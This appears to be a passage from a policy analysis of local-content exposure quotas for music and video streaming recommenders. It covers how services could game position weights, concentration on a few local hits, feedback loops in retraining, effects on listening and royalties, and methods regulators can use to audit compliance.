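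French radio stations also tried to limit the effect of their quota by moving older French songs to hours with fewer listeners. A streaming service would gain nothing from doing this under an exposure quota, which gives less credit for a smaller audience. It could still gain if the position weights were inaccurate. Under the logarithmic weights, local songs in the bottom five places of a ten-song list get 35% of the exposure, but they get only 22% of the attention if attention actually falls in proportion to 1/*j*. The service could then meet a 35% quota by putting local songs in those five places, where the legal weights are too high.

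To detect uneven compliance, a service should calculate each user's local share over a month or a quarter and look at the whole distribution. A rising average is a warning sign if the number of users near zero stays the same. Adding a low per-user quota to the aggregate one would fix this at moderate cost, as in the third row of the table. New users need a separate check. Measuring attention regularly would prevent a service from exploiting the weights.

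### Concentration on a few local hits

A boost applies equally to all local works, so it doesn't change their relative order. It therefore gives more exposure to local works that had only just missed a place, and for many users the added work may be the same song.

For instance, a song might need a predicted relevance of 0.50 to appear on each of 1,000 users' home pages. A Canadian hit scores 0.46 for all of them. Each user also has a different new Canadian song that scores 0.42. Adding 0.05 to the score of every Canadian song puts the hit on all 1,000 home pages and leaves out every new song. The next model will have 1,000 more observations of the hit and none of the new songs.

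Simulations suggest that retraining often makes such concentration worse. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) based its simulations on the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. Unlike the listeners in Lesota and colleagues' study, the simulated customers could also choose products without the recommender. With most of the recommenders, purchases became concentrated on fewer products overall, although individual customers bought a wider variety.

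An early lead may have nothing to do with quality. Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, simulated a social media feed whose 1,000 users reacted to posts at random. A post's early reactions predicted its later exposure almost perfectly when the feed ranked all posts by popularity, but not at all when it recommended posts liked by similar users. A local song that happens to do well in the first week of a quota could therefore keep its advantage under some ranking methods but not others.

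A group can also receive its full share of exposure while most of its members gain little. In *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues (2022) simulated a "people you may know" feature for 1,000 members of a social network. A majority group made up 65% of the members and began with 30% more connections each. This group received 75.5% of the exposure without a rule, and 66.3% under a rule that divided exposure in proportion to group size.

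The majority's lead in connections still grew, though more slowly. Its members asked for recommendations more often and were more likely to connect with the people they saw. Compared with no rule, the average minority member ended with 2.1 more connections but the median member with only one more, so some minority members gained far more than others. The scoring formula stayed the same, but it counted existing connections, so well-connected people kept getting better scores.

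In the 2024 study of female artists, a smaller proportion of women than of men received most of their group's exposure. This gap existed without re-ranking, so promoting women did not create it. FA\*IR narrowed the gap, particularly with one of the two underlying models. Promoting a group therefore doesn't have to increase concentration within it, but simply moving the group up the list may not reduce that concentration.

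The exposure share doesn't measure concentration, because it is 30% whether that exposure goes to ten local songs or ten thousand. A better indicator is the smallest number of titles that together account for half of all local exposure, compared with the same figure for foreign works. If the local figure falls after the quota begins and the foreign one doesn't, the quota is probably concentrating local exposure on fewer titles.

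One remedy is to adapt the French rule on repetition and limit how much of the quota the most-shown local titles can fill. The service could also reserve part of the quota for local works that few people have seen.

A general correction for popularity may not help local works. YouTube Music tested a component that estimates during training how much of an item's clicks are due to its position on the page rather than its appeal, then leaves out the effect of position when ranking. The least-shown fifth of items received 9.2% more impressions, and engagement with music that was new to the listener rose by 4.7%. However, engagement with releases from the past week fell by 3.4%, because new releases by popular artists had benefited from the old bias. If meeting a country's quota depends on a few local stars, the same correction could lower the local share.

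### What the model learns from quota exposure

A quota also creates data the service would not otherwise have collected, and those data can make local works look worse than they are. Say a service shows a Québec folk song 100 times to people who like folk, and they play it 20 times. The quota then adds 300 showings to people with little interest in folk, who play it six times. Total plays rise from 20 to 26, but the play rate falls from 20% to 6.5%.

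A good model can learn that a local song appeals to folk listeners and not to others. A simpler model, or a rule that demotes songs with low play rates, may show the song less to everyone, including folk listeners. A quota controller would respond by boosting the song more, which would send it to even less suitable users and lower its play rate again. This spiral is a theoretical prediction, and no live test has shown it for local works. The demotion of new releases on YouTube Music is the closest observed example of the first step, the loss of exposure.

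Forced exposure can also show that a model has underrated something. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a 2022 campaign on a large Chinese short-video platform. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips telling viewers to go to bed. For about a week, the platform boosted these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, and stopped the boost for each user once one clip had appeared.

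The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group saw a clip, compared with 2% of the second. Contrary to the campaign's aim, late-night use rose by 14.75% while it ran and was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after it ended. The mix of recommended videos also changed for weeks, with more games, anime and sport and less news.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content, and that the boost produced responses the system would not otherwise have had, which it used to update its recommendations. Random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign caused the higher use, but the evidence for this explanation is indirect. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose only from 2.03% to 2.04% in the eight weeks after the campaign, while games gained much more. The estimates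 also imply that seeing one short clip nearly doubled late-night use among those who saw it because of the boost, a surprisingly large effect.

Still, the experiment shows that a brief boost can be followed by lasting changes in what a service recommends. The direction of change under a local quota would depend on how accurately the model had predicted the appeal of local songs. If its predictions were too low because it rarely showed those songs, the quota could correct the error and eventually become unnecessary for some users. More exposure would mostly produce more skips if the predictions were already accurate.

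A service can check whether its model had underrated local works or is being damaged by the quota data if it records, for each showing, whether the work would have appeared without the boost. It can then compare the play rate of local works shown only because of the boost with the model's prediction. A rate above the prediction suggests that the model had underrated them. If the rate is lower, and predictions for local works then also fall among users who already liked them, the quota data are probably damaging the model.

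The service can exempt showings required by the quota from rules that demote unclicked items. It can also label the showings that came from the boost, so that training can account for them separately. Another common correction is to give more weight in training to items that had little chance of being shown. Ranganathan and colleagues tried versions of this correction but found the training unstable, and never tested them on users.

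The researchers had more success with a boost that grew with the model's uncertainty about an item. Engagement rose by 7.75% for releases from the past day and 3.3% for those from the past week, with no significant loss on the home page overall. Artist diversity fell by almost 1%. Engagement with day-old releases also rose by 5.3% when the researchers added the component that estimates uncertainty but didn't use its estimates in the ranking. They can't yet explain why, so the boost may account for only part of the gains.

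The same idea could guide how a service meets a quota. A service that has to show more local music could favour songs it has little data on and show them to users who might like them. It would then learn something useful from each showing, and new artists would get some of the exposure that might otherwise go to established hits.

### From training data to live traffic

A model can satisfy a quota on the data used to train it and miss the quota with real users. Part of the difference is sampling error. *Fairness Through Regularization for Learning to Rank* (2021) proves a limit on it for rankings, which in simplified form is:

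$$V_{\text{new}} \le V_{\text{training}} + \varepsilon(n)$$

Here *V* measures how far the rankings violate a fairness rule, and *ε* is an allowance that shrinks towards zero as the number of training queries *n* grows. With enough data, a model that satisfies the rule in training will therefore nearly satisfy it on new queries of the same kind.

Engineers can reduce the gap between compliance in training and compliance on new data by enforcing the rule on a separate dataset. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) treat training as a game in which one player adjusts the model to predict accurately on the training data and the other enforces the constraint on separate data. The constraint then held up considerably better on new data, both in theory and in experiments. The experiments used models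 that classify items rather than rank them, but a streaming service could divide its data in the same way.

Another precaution is to train the model for a higher quota than the law requires. *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (2026) uses a similar margin for a ranking model that must keep the exposure of two groups almost equal. The limit is stricter in training than in the final evaluation, to allow for random variation between small batches of data.

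A per-user quota needs a larger margin than a quota on the average across many lists. If the local share varies between lists with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the average of 10,000 independent lists has a standard error of 0.25 points, and a target of 30.5% would give about a 97.5% chance of reaching 30%. For a single user with 40 lists, the standard error is 4 points, and the target would have to be about 38% for the same chance. The margin may have to be even larger because lists for the same user tend to resemble each other. Platforms can therefore enforce a per-user quota better by correcting each user's share as it develops than by relying on a prediction.

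More data and wider margins don't help if live conditions differ from those in training. In a ten-song list with local songs in places 4, 6, 8 and 10, the local songs get 30.6% of the exposure, enough for a 30% quota. If a phone app displays only the first five songs, the local share falls to 14.6%, but a service that calculated compliance from the full list would still record 30.6%.

Steps between scoring and display can also change the result. In the simulation by Akpinar and colleagues, the rule applied to every set of recommendations, yet the majority received slightly more than its 65% share of exposure. One likely reason is that the method for drawing a ranking from the calculated probabilities was approximate. On a commercial service, rules about variety or repeated items may run after the quota step and change the positions of local works again.

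Replacing the model can have a larger effect. When YouTube Music added its correction for position, predicted click rates moved closer together, and the parts of the system that used them needed new settings. A fixed boost moves a song up many more places when scores are close together, so the local share could jump or drop when a new model goes live, even if the old and new models rank the songs in the same order before the boost.

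All these failures show up as a gap between the planned exposure share and the share calculated from works that actually appeared on screens. A service should compare the two separately for each type of device, part of the app and version of the model. It can also try a new model on a small share of its traffic to find the boost it needs. The trial should last at least as long as the period covered by the training data. A few days are not enough, since the boost for new releases on YouTube Music looked successful for about that long. The service should also keep monitoring after the launch, because the new model will learn mainly from its own recommendations only once everyone is using it.

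## What a larger share of exposure changes in listening and production

A music service can hold local works at 30% of exposure for years and change little about what people hear, because most listening doesn't start with a recommendation. People search for songs, play albums they know and return to playlists they made. A quota affects artists' income only through the listening that the service selects. It leads to new works only if that income, or the hope of it, persuades someone to make them.

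### How much listening a recommender controls

*A geographical bias in a music streaming market* (Lumeau, Moreau and colleagues, 2024) covers about 15 million streams over six months of 2019 by 5,500 randomly selected French subscribers to one of Europe's main music services. Users' own searches accounted for 48.1% of streams, playlists they had made for 28.3%, algorithmic recommendations for 19.1%, and playlists by the service or a record company for 4.4%.

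The service and the record companies therefore selected 23.5% of the music. If people play recommended songs in proportion to their exposure, and choose the rest of their music as before, then

$$\Delta L = r\,\Delta E$$

Here Δ*E* is the change in the local exposure share, *r* is the fraction of listening that comes from recommendations and playlists, and Δ*L* is the change in the local share of all listening. The table shows the effect of raising the local exposure share by ten percentage points.

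| Service | Share of listening or viewing that the service selects | Rise in the local share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| European music service, 2019 | 23.5% | 2.4 points |
| Spotify, 2018, according to its chief executive | just over 30% | 3 points |
| Short-video app where the feed is nearly everything (hypothetical) | 95% | 9.5 points |

The same quota could therefore change viewing on a short-video app about four times as much as listening on the European music service. Recent figures for music are scarce. *Recommandations algorithmiques et découverte des contenus francophones* (Jamet, Lumeau and colleagues, 2025) still relies on Spotify's 2018 statement.

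According to the appendix of the 2024 paper, the 23.5% is an average over songs, so a song played once in a month counts as much as one played 15,000 times. Weighting by plays could give a higher or lower figure.

It may also understate the service's influence, because if a user saves a recommended song to a playlist and plays it for a year, all the later plays count as the user's own choice. In *Study on the discoverability of diverse European cultural content*, a report for the European Commission, Clarke, Vroonhof and colleagues (2026) add that the items a platform displays first influence even active choices.

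### Do recommendations favour American songs?

A quota has more to correct if recommendations already favour foreign music. Matrosova and colleagues found that offline tests of research models gave conflicting answers about whether they do, but Lumeau and colleagues had records of recommendations that people followed. For each song in each month, they took the percentage of plays that the service or a record company "pushed" and subtracted the percentage that users chose. A song with 40% pushed plays and 60% chosen plays scores −20 points. They then compared songs from different countries, allowing for differences in genre, popularity, age and type of label.

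A higher score for American songs than for French ones suggests that the service promotes American songs more than users' own choices would explain. Popularity alone should not raise the score, because users would also choose popular songs more often themselves.

American songs scored 9.8 points higher than French ones. The score rises by two points when one play in a hundred moves from chosen to pushed, so American songs had about five more pushed plays in every hundred. The difference for British songs was slightly larger.

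The paper's main claim is that, outside the most-played 1% of songs, the American advantage over French songs was larger in the back catalogue (songs more than ten years old) than among recent songs. This extra advantage came only from algorithmic recommendations, and music from Britain or other countries did not have it.

However, playlists were not neutral. The paper's separate estimates for algorithms and playlists together imply the following differences between American and French songs of the same age.

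| American songs outside the top 1% | Plays from algorithms | Plays from playlists | Plays users chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than two years old | +1.9 points | +3.6 points | −5.5 points |
| More than ten years old | +4.6 points | +1.7 points | −6.3 points |

Playlists therefore favoured American songs too, mainly recent ones. A quota that covered only algorithmic recommendations would miss this.

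The score can also differ for reasons other than bias. If fans of French rap put their favourite songs in their own playlists and play them every day, those plays count as chosen. This lowers the score of French songs even if the service recommends French and American music equally. Lumeau and colleagues checked whether the people who relied most on recommendations were simply fans of old American music, and found a weak tendency in the opposite direction.

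The data also include only songs that people played. Measuring how often the service recommended French songs that users ignored requires data on the recommendations themselves. Jamet and colleagues ran an experiment to measure the local share of recommendations in France and Québec, by language and by place of production. The people they interviewed said they made limited use of algorithmic recommendations to discover music in French.

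Lumeau and colleagues also compared paid streaming with downloads in France over 36 weeks of 2017. American songs made up 38.7% of back-catalogue streams and 29.7% of back-catalogue downloads, while French songs made up 27.6% of streams and 30.8% of downloads. Among songs available both ways, old American songs had a 34% higher market share on streaming than in downloads, relative to old French songs.

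Combining the paper's figures for chart and other songs gives French music about 46% of streams and 45% of downloads, so French music as a whole did no worse on streaming. American music had 23% of streams and 20% of downloads, and British music had 11% of streams and 18% of downloads. Overall, the American gain came at the expense of British songs.

Downloads count a song once, when someone buys it, whereas streaming counts every play, so a much-loved old song can do better on streaming than in downloads even if no recommender promotes it. The researchers suggest several reasons why algorithms might favour old American songs, including training on worldwide listening data, in which American music is prominent, and pressure from the owners of valuable catalogues. They didn't test these explanations.

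### What a place on a playlist adds

Evidence that exposure causes listening comes mostly from Spotify's playlists. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2020), in *Platforms, Power, and Promotion*, used daily streams of the 200 most-played songs in each of 26 countries in 2017. Editors choose popular songs for playlists, so simply comparing songs on and off a playlist would exaggerate its effect. The paper therefore uses a different comparison for each kind of playlist.

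| Playlist | What the researchers compared | Added streams per song |
|---|---|---|
| Today's Top Hits | The same song just before and after it joined or left the list | 19.4 million |
| Global Top 50 | Songs that just made the list and songs that just missed it | 3.0 million |
| New Music Friday (US), first place | The same song at different ranks in different countries | 14 million |

Being listed on Today's Top Hits, a Spotify playlist that had 18.5 million followers, added almost a quarter of the average listed song's total streams. Those added streams were worth about $77,000 in payments from Spotify at the time.

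Part of a playlist's apparent effect comes from the editors' choice of songs. On New Music Friday, songs in first place were over 80 percentage points more likely to enter a country's top 200 than songs in 50th place. When Aguiar and Waldfogel compared the same song across countries, the difference shrank to just under 50 points. The difference was about 18 points for tenth place and 4 for twentieth. Songs stay on the list for only a week, but the effect of a high place was still visible 100 days later.

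These are some of the largest playlists in the world, and the data cover only songs successful enough to reach a top 200. In *Driving Music Demand in the Age of Streaming*, Wlömert, Papies and van Heerde (2025) studied more ordinary placements. They examined 200,455 cases in which a song was added to a playlist and later removed from it, and compared each with a similar song. Streams rose by an average of 8.5% while the song was on the playlist and remained 4% higher afterwards.

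How much a playlist raises a song's streams depends heavily on the song and the playlist. UNSW Business School's *How playlists shape music streaming revenue and demand* reports that streams rose 14.6% for songs with the least previous playlist exposure, compared with 3.4% for those with the most. A quota would probably help unknown local artists more than established ones in percentage terms, if the service gave them the added exposure. Playlists with the most followers raised streams by 21.6%, while those with the fewest had no effect.

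Songs that had often appeared with the playlist's other songs gained 12.4%, while those that had rarely done so gained 3.9%. But songs that fitted the playlist less well kept more of their gains after leaving it. A per-user quota would show local songs to many people who rarely play them, so it might add few plays at first but win some lasting listeners.

Moreau, Viotto da Cruz and Wikström (2025), in *Consumer satisfaction with new content discovery through algorithmic and human recommendations*, followed 9,778 subscribers to see whether they chose to return to new songs they had first heard through a recommendation. Algorithms were generally better than human-made playlists at introducing songs that people went back to, particularly songs by lesser-known artists, but human recommendations did better when the artist was new to the listener.

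None of these studies estimates the effect on local music as a whole. A Canadian song may gain millions of streams from a playlist, but if it replaced another Canadian song on the list, total listening to Canadian music may hardly change.

### Skipping, searching and leaving

The 2.4-point figure assumes that people play the added local songs as readily as the foreign songs they replace. If they play the added songs half as often, raising the local share of exposure from 30% to 40% raises the local share of recommended plays to only about 37%. If 30% of the music people choose for themselves is also local, the local share of all listening then rises by about 1.5 points.

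The loss may be small when songs start automatically, because someone who is cooking or working may not bother to skip. Those plays earn the same royalties as songs that people choose. The loss is probably larger on a home page, where a user has to select something. In the YouTube Music test described in the previous section, boosting new releases reduced home page engagement by 0.28%. A demanding local quota could have a larger effect. No published field experiment seems to have recommended more local music to randomly selected users and counted how many skipped it, searched for something else or left the service.

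Users can also rely less on recommendations. Suppose that a fifth of recommended listening moves to searches and personal playlists, where 30% of the music is still local. If people play the remaining recommendations in proportion to exposure, the quota's effect falls from 2.4 points to 1.9. The exposure share stays at 40%, because it measures only the mix of works the service shows. A service should therefore also record how much listening comes from recommendations.

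Hervas-Drane and Noam (2017), in *Peer-to-peer file sharing and cultural trade protectionism*, study file sharing as a more complete way to escape a quota. In their model, people in two countries like variety, and each government values the consumption of domestic works for its own sake. A quota keeps some foreign works out of legal distribution, but file sharing gives people access to every work at a small cost.

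People use file sharing to get the foreign works that the quota keeps out. The quota then no longer protects domestic works, and people spend time and effort getting around it. Domestic works also face more competition for attention, so fewer of them are worth subsidising. The government may do best to abolish the quota and cut subsidised production, even though it still wants people to consume domestic works.

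The model assumes that people have no preference for works from their own country and that governments can't block file sharing or punish it severely. If people do prefer some local works, fewer of them will try to avoid the quota by sharing files.

An exposure quota also leaves foreign works in the catalogue, so users don't need piracy to find them. This makes the quota less restrictive but easier to avoid, since users can search for a foreign song in a few seconds. By the model's logic, the quota can change a choice only when the user cares too little about it to make that effort. That may be true of a lot of background listening, but probably of few films that people set aside an evening to watch.

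Some users might instead move to a service that the quota doesn't cover. Their listening would disappear from the regulated service's figures, and its local exposure share could stay high even as the service lost subscribers.

### From listening to new works

Music services generally divide a pool of royalties according to streams, so a larger local share of listening moves money from foreign to local rights holders. The closest evidence for a whole group of suppliers is about independent record labels. Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen found in *Platform Power Struggle* that independent labels' share of new-music promotion on Spotify's playlists rose from 38% in late 2017 to 55% in early 2020. This helps explain why the major labels' share of Spotify's royalties reportedly fell over the same period. But independent labels may also have gained for other reasons, such as releasing more songs.

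The added income would be small for a typical song. If the local share of listening rises from 30% to 32.4%, local songs get about 8% more streams on average. At the rate of roughly $0.006 per stream given by UNSW Business School, a song with a million streams a year would earn just under $500 on top of its current $6,000. That would rarely decide whether someone records an album. If the local share started at 10%, the same 2.4-point increase would raise average streams by almost a quarter, giving producers a stronger incentive.

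*Playlist-Induced Spillovers*, a study of emerging independent artists who asked Spotify to consider their songs, found that those chosen for editorial playlists gained streams and were also more likely to tour. Royalty figures could therefore understate the value of exposure for some artists, because they leave out concert income.

A spending duty supports production more directly than an exposure quota because it can fund works before they have an audience, and the law can require those works to be new. An exposure quota rewards finished works, including old ones. Songs more than ten years old made up about 20% of paid streaming in the 2017 French data, so part of the money from a quota could go to the owners of rights to old local hits. Companies have already bought many catalogues of such songs as investments, and one, Hipgnosis, had spent £1.2 billion by early 2021. A government that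 wants new music could set a separate minimum for recent local songs.

There is no obvious shortage of recordings. According to Clarke and colleagues, streaming services offered 184 million tracks in 2023, and people had streamed nearly 80 million of them fewer than ten times. Added exposure could give artists and labels a reason to spend more on each song rather than release more songs, but no study appears to have measured how added exposure on a streaming service affects the number or quality of new local works.

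The incentive works differently for films and series. Video services often pay a fixed fee for a programme, so its producer may earn nothing from extra viewing until the next contract. But a service that has to show local programmes prominently will lose less viewing if they are good, so an exposure quota gives it a reason to commission programmes people want to watch. A spending duty alone may not do this. Combining the two could stop a service from meeting its spending duty with programmes it then hides.

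### Growth of local music without streaming quotas

Opponents of regulation argue that streaming already helps local music. Lumeau and colleagues cite a study of 79 countries by Spotify researchers, which found that people increasingly chose local music between 2014 and 2019. In the French streaming data for 2017, French songs made up 55% of listening to the most popular 1% of songs, although no quota applied to streaming services.

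Clarke and colleagues found that domestic artists made 24% of the songs in top streaming charts in the European countries studied, and artists from other EU countries made 14%. Local-language rap and related styles were particularly successful. Their analysis suggests that recommenders can detect a taste for national music in people who already listen to it, but this doesn't help people who have never tried it.

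An earlier study that Lumeau and colleagues summarise found that local music did worse on Spotify charts in 17 countries in 2014–15 than in physical sales and downloads. The gains went to music from small countries rather than to American music. This is compatible with a rise in local listening on streaming services over time, because local music could have started from a lower share there.

People may also listen to a wider variety of both local and foreign music. Using French survey data from 2018, Coavoux and Aussant (2025) found that people who used streaming platforms had more diverse and cosmopolitan tastes than similar people who didn't. That is good for cultural diversity, but it doesn't show whether the local share is high enough.

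France is also an imperfect example of growth without quotas, because its radio stations still had to play songs in French. Listeners may have heard songs on the radio and then searched for them on streaming services, so radio quotas could have contributed to the strong position of French songs there.

Evidence from Canada is harder for both supporters and opponents of quotas to explain. A report by Will Page, Spotify's former chief economist, for the trade group Music Canada found that only about 10% of the 10,000 most-streamed tracks in Canada were Canadian. In Britain, which has no comparable radio quota, about 40% of the most popular streamed music was domestic, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Canada an unsung heavyweight of global music*. Decades of radio quotas did not give Canadian music a large share of streaming at home. But Britain has a much larger music industry, and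 the Canadian share might have been even lower without the quotas.

Canadian artists do well abroad, ranking third by country in worldwide streams of the top 1,000 singles. Page warns that a quota could damage this success by pairing Canadian "small fish" only with one another. Many recommenders learn which songs go together from what people play together. If Canadian listeners heard a new band mainly alongside other little-known Canadian bands, the recommender might stop suggesting it to British fans of similar music.

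That could happen if a service met its quota with separate playlists of Canadian music. It is less likely if the service adds Canadian songs to playlists with well-known foreign ones, because the model then learns to connect them. A service could also train its model for foreign users on foreign listening alone, but a new Canadian band might have too little foreign listening for the model to learn from.

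## Checking compliance

A regulator can check a radio station's quota from a recording of its broadcasts, but a streaming app shows each user a different list. To estimate local content's share of exposure, the regulator has to find out what many users saw. It can use the service's own logs, run test accounts, or ask real users to donate their data.

### The service's own logs

The records that a streaming service uses to train its recommender normally include an impression log, which lists what the service showed each user. No other source covers every user, so a regulator needs a complete and accurate log to calculate the exposure share instead of estimating it.

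The company subject to the quota also keeps the logs used to check compliance, so it could falsify them. Logs can also be wrong by accident, for example if they include works that never appeared on the user's screen.

Access to logs depends on the law. In Canada, the CRTC can demand any information it considers necessary, except information that identifies audience members. In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request non-public data from very large platforms and search engines. Article 40 generally doesn't cover subscription catalogues such as Netflix, because the Act defines a platform as a service that publishes its users' material.

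Research under Article 40 must also concern certain risks to society, which *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) lists as the spread of illegal content and risks to democracy, fundamental rights and public health. A study of local music would have to fit one of these categories. The EU opened its portal for data requests in October 2025, but *Puppets or partners?* (2026) reports that platforms have delayed or refused requests even for public data. A quota law would work better if it specified which records services must keep and who may inspect them.

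### Audits of home pages

Researchers without access to a service's logs can still record what it shows to people it knows nothing about. In *The visibility of audiovisual works on TVOD*, written for the European Audiovisual Observatory, Fontaine (2021) analysed the home pages of 54 services that rent or sell films in eight EU countries and Britain. In October 2021, the average service used about 1,250 promotional spots to promote about 100 titles, or 1% of its catalogue.

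European works got 32% of the promotional spots, the same as their share of the catalogues, but only 25 of the 54 services gave European films more than 30% of their spots. The ten most promoted European films took 69% of the spots for European films, while the ten most promoted films of any origin took 37% of all film spots.

The result also depends on whether an auditor counts titles or spots. European works made up 41% of the titles that services promoted at least once, nine points more than their share of spots. Catalogues have a similar gap. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *US works dominate European VOD availability*, European works are 46% of the individual titles available in the EU but 32% of all appearances in catalogues, because the typical American title is available on more services.

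Fontaine counted every spot equally and left out rows based on a user's viewing history. Sørensen (2025), in *Performance Indicators for Public Service VoD*, also avoided personalisation, by never logging in. Between December 2019 and February 2025, Sørensen recorded the front pages of 20 public broadcasters' video services in five countries, collecting 3.4 million programme appearances. The German news service Tagesschau24 abruptly changed the number of programmes on its page about four times, so a week's sample could have misrepresented the whole period. Cleaning the data took most of the research time.

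Lobato and van Es (2025) point out in *Video-on-Demand Research* that public broadcasters are generally easier to study this way than subscription services. Iordache, García Leiva and Raats (2025) therefore did much of their work for *Close Contact for Context* by hand. They opened new accounts on Netflix, Prime Video, Apple TV+ and Disney+ in Spain and Belgium and watched nothing on them. Twice a week in October 2023, they searched the home pages for newly added European works and saved screenshots. In November 2024, they followed five to fifteen titles on each service in Spain for four weeks.

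In the first month, 15–37% of the titles that services added were European, depending on the service and country. Only originals and exclusives reached the top banner. Some licensed European titles never appeared on the home page, including nine short films that Disney+ added on a single day, even though all nine would help meet a catalogue quota.

Prime Video's "Made in Europe" section included *American Psycho*, so auditors need their own labels for European titles. Audits also need to account for page length. Prime Video's home page had 90–100 rows, compared with roughly 20–40 on the other services, so a title halfway down is much harder to reach on Prime Video.

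New accounts may be a poor guide to what subscribers see. Netflix showed the American series *Prison Break* in the top banner in every screenshot for four weeks in 2024, while the rest of the page kept changing. Iordache and colleagues suspect this happened because the new accounts had no viewing history. They conclude that no study has convincingly captured how personalised recommendations change as someone uses a service.

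### Test accounts with a history

An auditor can give test accounts a history by having them watch videos. In *Empire Amplifier*, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) did this to find out whether YouTube steers children in Kyrgyzstan towards Russian. They first opened YouTube with 232 new accounts in the capital, Bishkek, and 232 in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian. In both places, the top six recommendations included about as many Russian videos as Kyrgyz ones.

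The researchers then had other accounts watch ten videos for children or adults, in either Kyrgyz or Russian, and browse for eight steps. Accounts that had watched Kyrgyz children's videos tended to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than new accounts did, which an audit that used only new accounts would have missed.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, used a language model to make test accounts behave more like people. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days in November 2024. Each had one of 14 personas, and the model decided which posts that person would like or ignore. The researchers also varied the profile's age, gender or location within each persona. On average, these changes made almost no difference to what X showed, but they did have an effect for some personas, and not always in the same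 direction. A platform's average share of local content could similarly hide groups of users who see very little of it.

The auditor chooses the personas, so estimating the national exposure share from their average also requires knowing how many real users resemble each one. Audit results can also become outdated quickly. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) spent about nine person-months repeating earlier audits and found that much had changed in three years. Using a different metric could also reverse their findings. The data they requested from TikTok on their test accounts suggested that the recommender may have ignored some of the accounts' likes and follows.

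Test accounts work only if the service doesn't recognise them. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) discusses how this deception can create legal problems for researchers. A quota law could remove that risk by authorising auditors to use test accounts.

### Data from real users

People in the EU have a right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and can share it with researchers. Van Es, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring VoD Services through Data Donations*, asked 401 people in the Netherlands for their Netflix data, and 126 (31%) provided it. The files covered 51,635 interactions with television shows in 2023. About 31% of the shows were European. Dutch shows made up only 2%, but more than half of the participants tried at least one.

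These files record what people played, when, for how long and on what device, but not what Netflix showed them, so they can't measure exposure. Someone who watched no Dutch series may have scrolled past twenty of them or never been shown one. Donors may also differ from other users, since earlier studies found that younger and more educated people were more willing to take part.

EU law sets no standard for what the files must contain, according to *Setting the Course but Forgetting to Steer* (2026). A quota law could require services to include impressions and positions, which would make donations much more useful for checking compliance.

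### How many accounts an estimate needs

Suppose an auditor wants to estimate a local share of about 30% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. If every impression were independent, the number required would be

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{0.01^2} \approx 8{,}070$$

Impressions from one account are not independent, because a user who has just seen a local song is more likely than average to see another. If each account provides *m* impressions and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the auditor has to multiply *n* by

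$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 50 impressions per account and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 10.8. The auditor then needs about 87,000 impressions from some 1,750 accounts. Collecting more from each account hardly helps:

| Impressions per account | Accounts needed | Total impressions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,070 | 8,070 |
| 10 | 2,260 | 22,600 |
| 50 | 1,750 | 87,000 |
| 200 | 1,650 | 329,000 |

A correlation of 0.2 means that local shares vary across users with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. If the correlation were 0.4, the auditor would need about 3,320 accounts with 50 impressions each. To estimate the share separately for ten regions, each to within one percentage point, the auditor would need ten times as many accounts as for a single national estimate.

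By the same calculation, an audit the size of the one on X would have a margin of error of about 1.2 points, but only if its accounts were a random sample of users. With 126 donors, the margin would be at least 3.6 points, no matter how much data each donor provided.

Checking whether a service's log is accurate takes far less work. The auditor can record what some test accounts see and compare it with the log entries for those accounts. If one entry in a hundred is wrong and the errors are random, 300 comparisons have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Some comparisons should use screen recordings from volunteers, in case the service treats test accounts differently. Once the log has passed this check, the regulator can use it to calculate the share of local content shown to all users.

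### What a compliance report should contain

Judging compliance takes more than a single percentage or the impression counts and click-through rates that the CRTC suggests. The table shows an example of a fuller report for a hypothetical music service with a 30% aggregate quota.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Surfaces (parts of the app) | Home page 33% local, autoplay 29%; searches for a named artist excluded |
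| Period and users | January to March, all users in the country |
| Position weights | Measured separately for each surface in the previous October |
| Source of labels | The regulator's database, plus artists' own declarations |
| Unlabelled works | 6% of exposure, counted as foreign |
| Exposure share | 31% |
| Spread across users | Lowest tenth of users at 4% or less; median 27%; highest tenth at 68% or more |
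| Concentration | 40 local titles account for half of local exposure; 210 foreign titles for half of foreign exposure |
| Major retraining on 10 February | 32% in the four weeks before, 29% in the four weeks after |

This service meets the quota, but a tenth of its users see almost no local music and a few titles get much of the local exposure. The fall in local share after retraining also needs watching, since the share kept drifting under some models in the simulation by Lesota and colleagues. The report has to name the source of the labels because Matrosova and colleagues found that changing it can move the local share by many percentage points.

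The report should also include the share of the service's total exposure that comes from surfaces the report does not cover. *Regulating Discoverability in Subscription Video-on-Demand Services* (Lobato and Scarlata, 2022) lists home screens, recommendation rows, search results, autoplay trailers, reminders and push notifications among the ways people find things to watch.

### Why the log should include probabilities

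A regulator may also want to know what would have happened under a different ranking, for instance if a service claims that a higher quota would greatly reduce listening. If the service has saved the candidate works and their scores, an auditor can sort them by another rule and see which would have come first. But the auditor can't tell how users would have responded to works they never saw, and those responses would have influenced later lists.

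An auditor can estimate the responses if the service makes some choices at random and logs the probability of each one. The method uses the occasions when the service happened to show what the other ranking would have shown, and gives more weight to those that were less likely:

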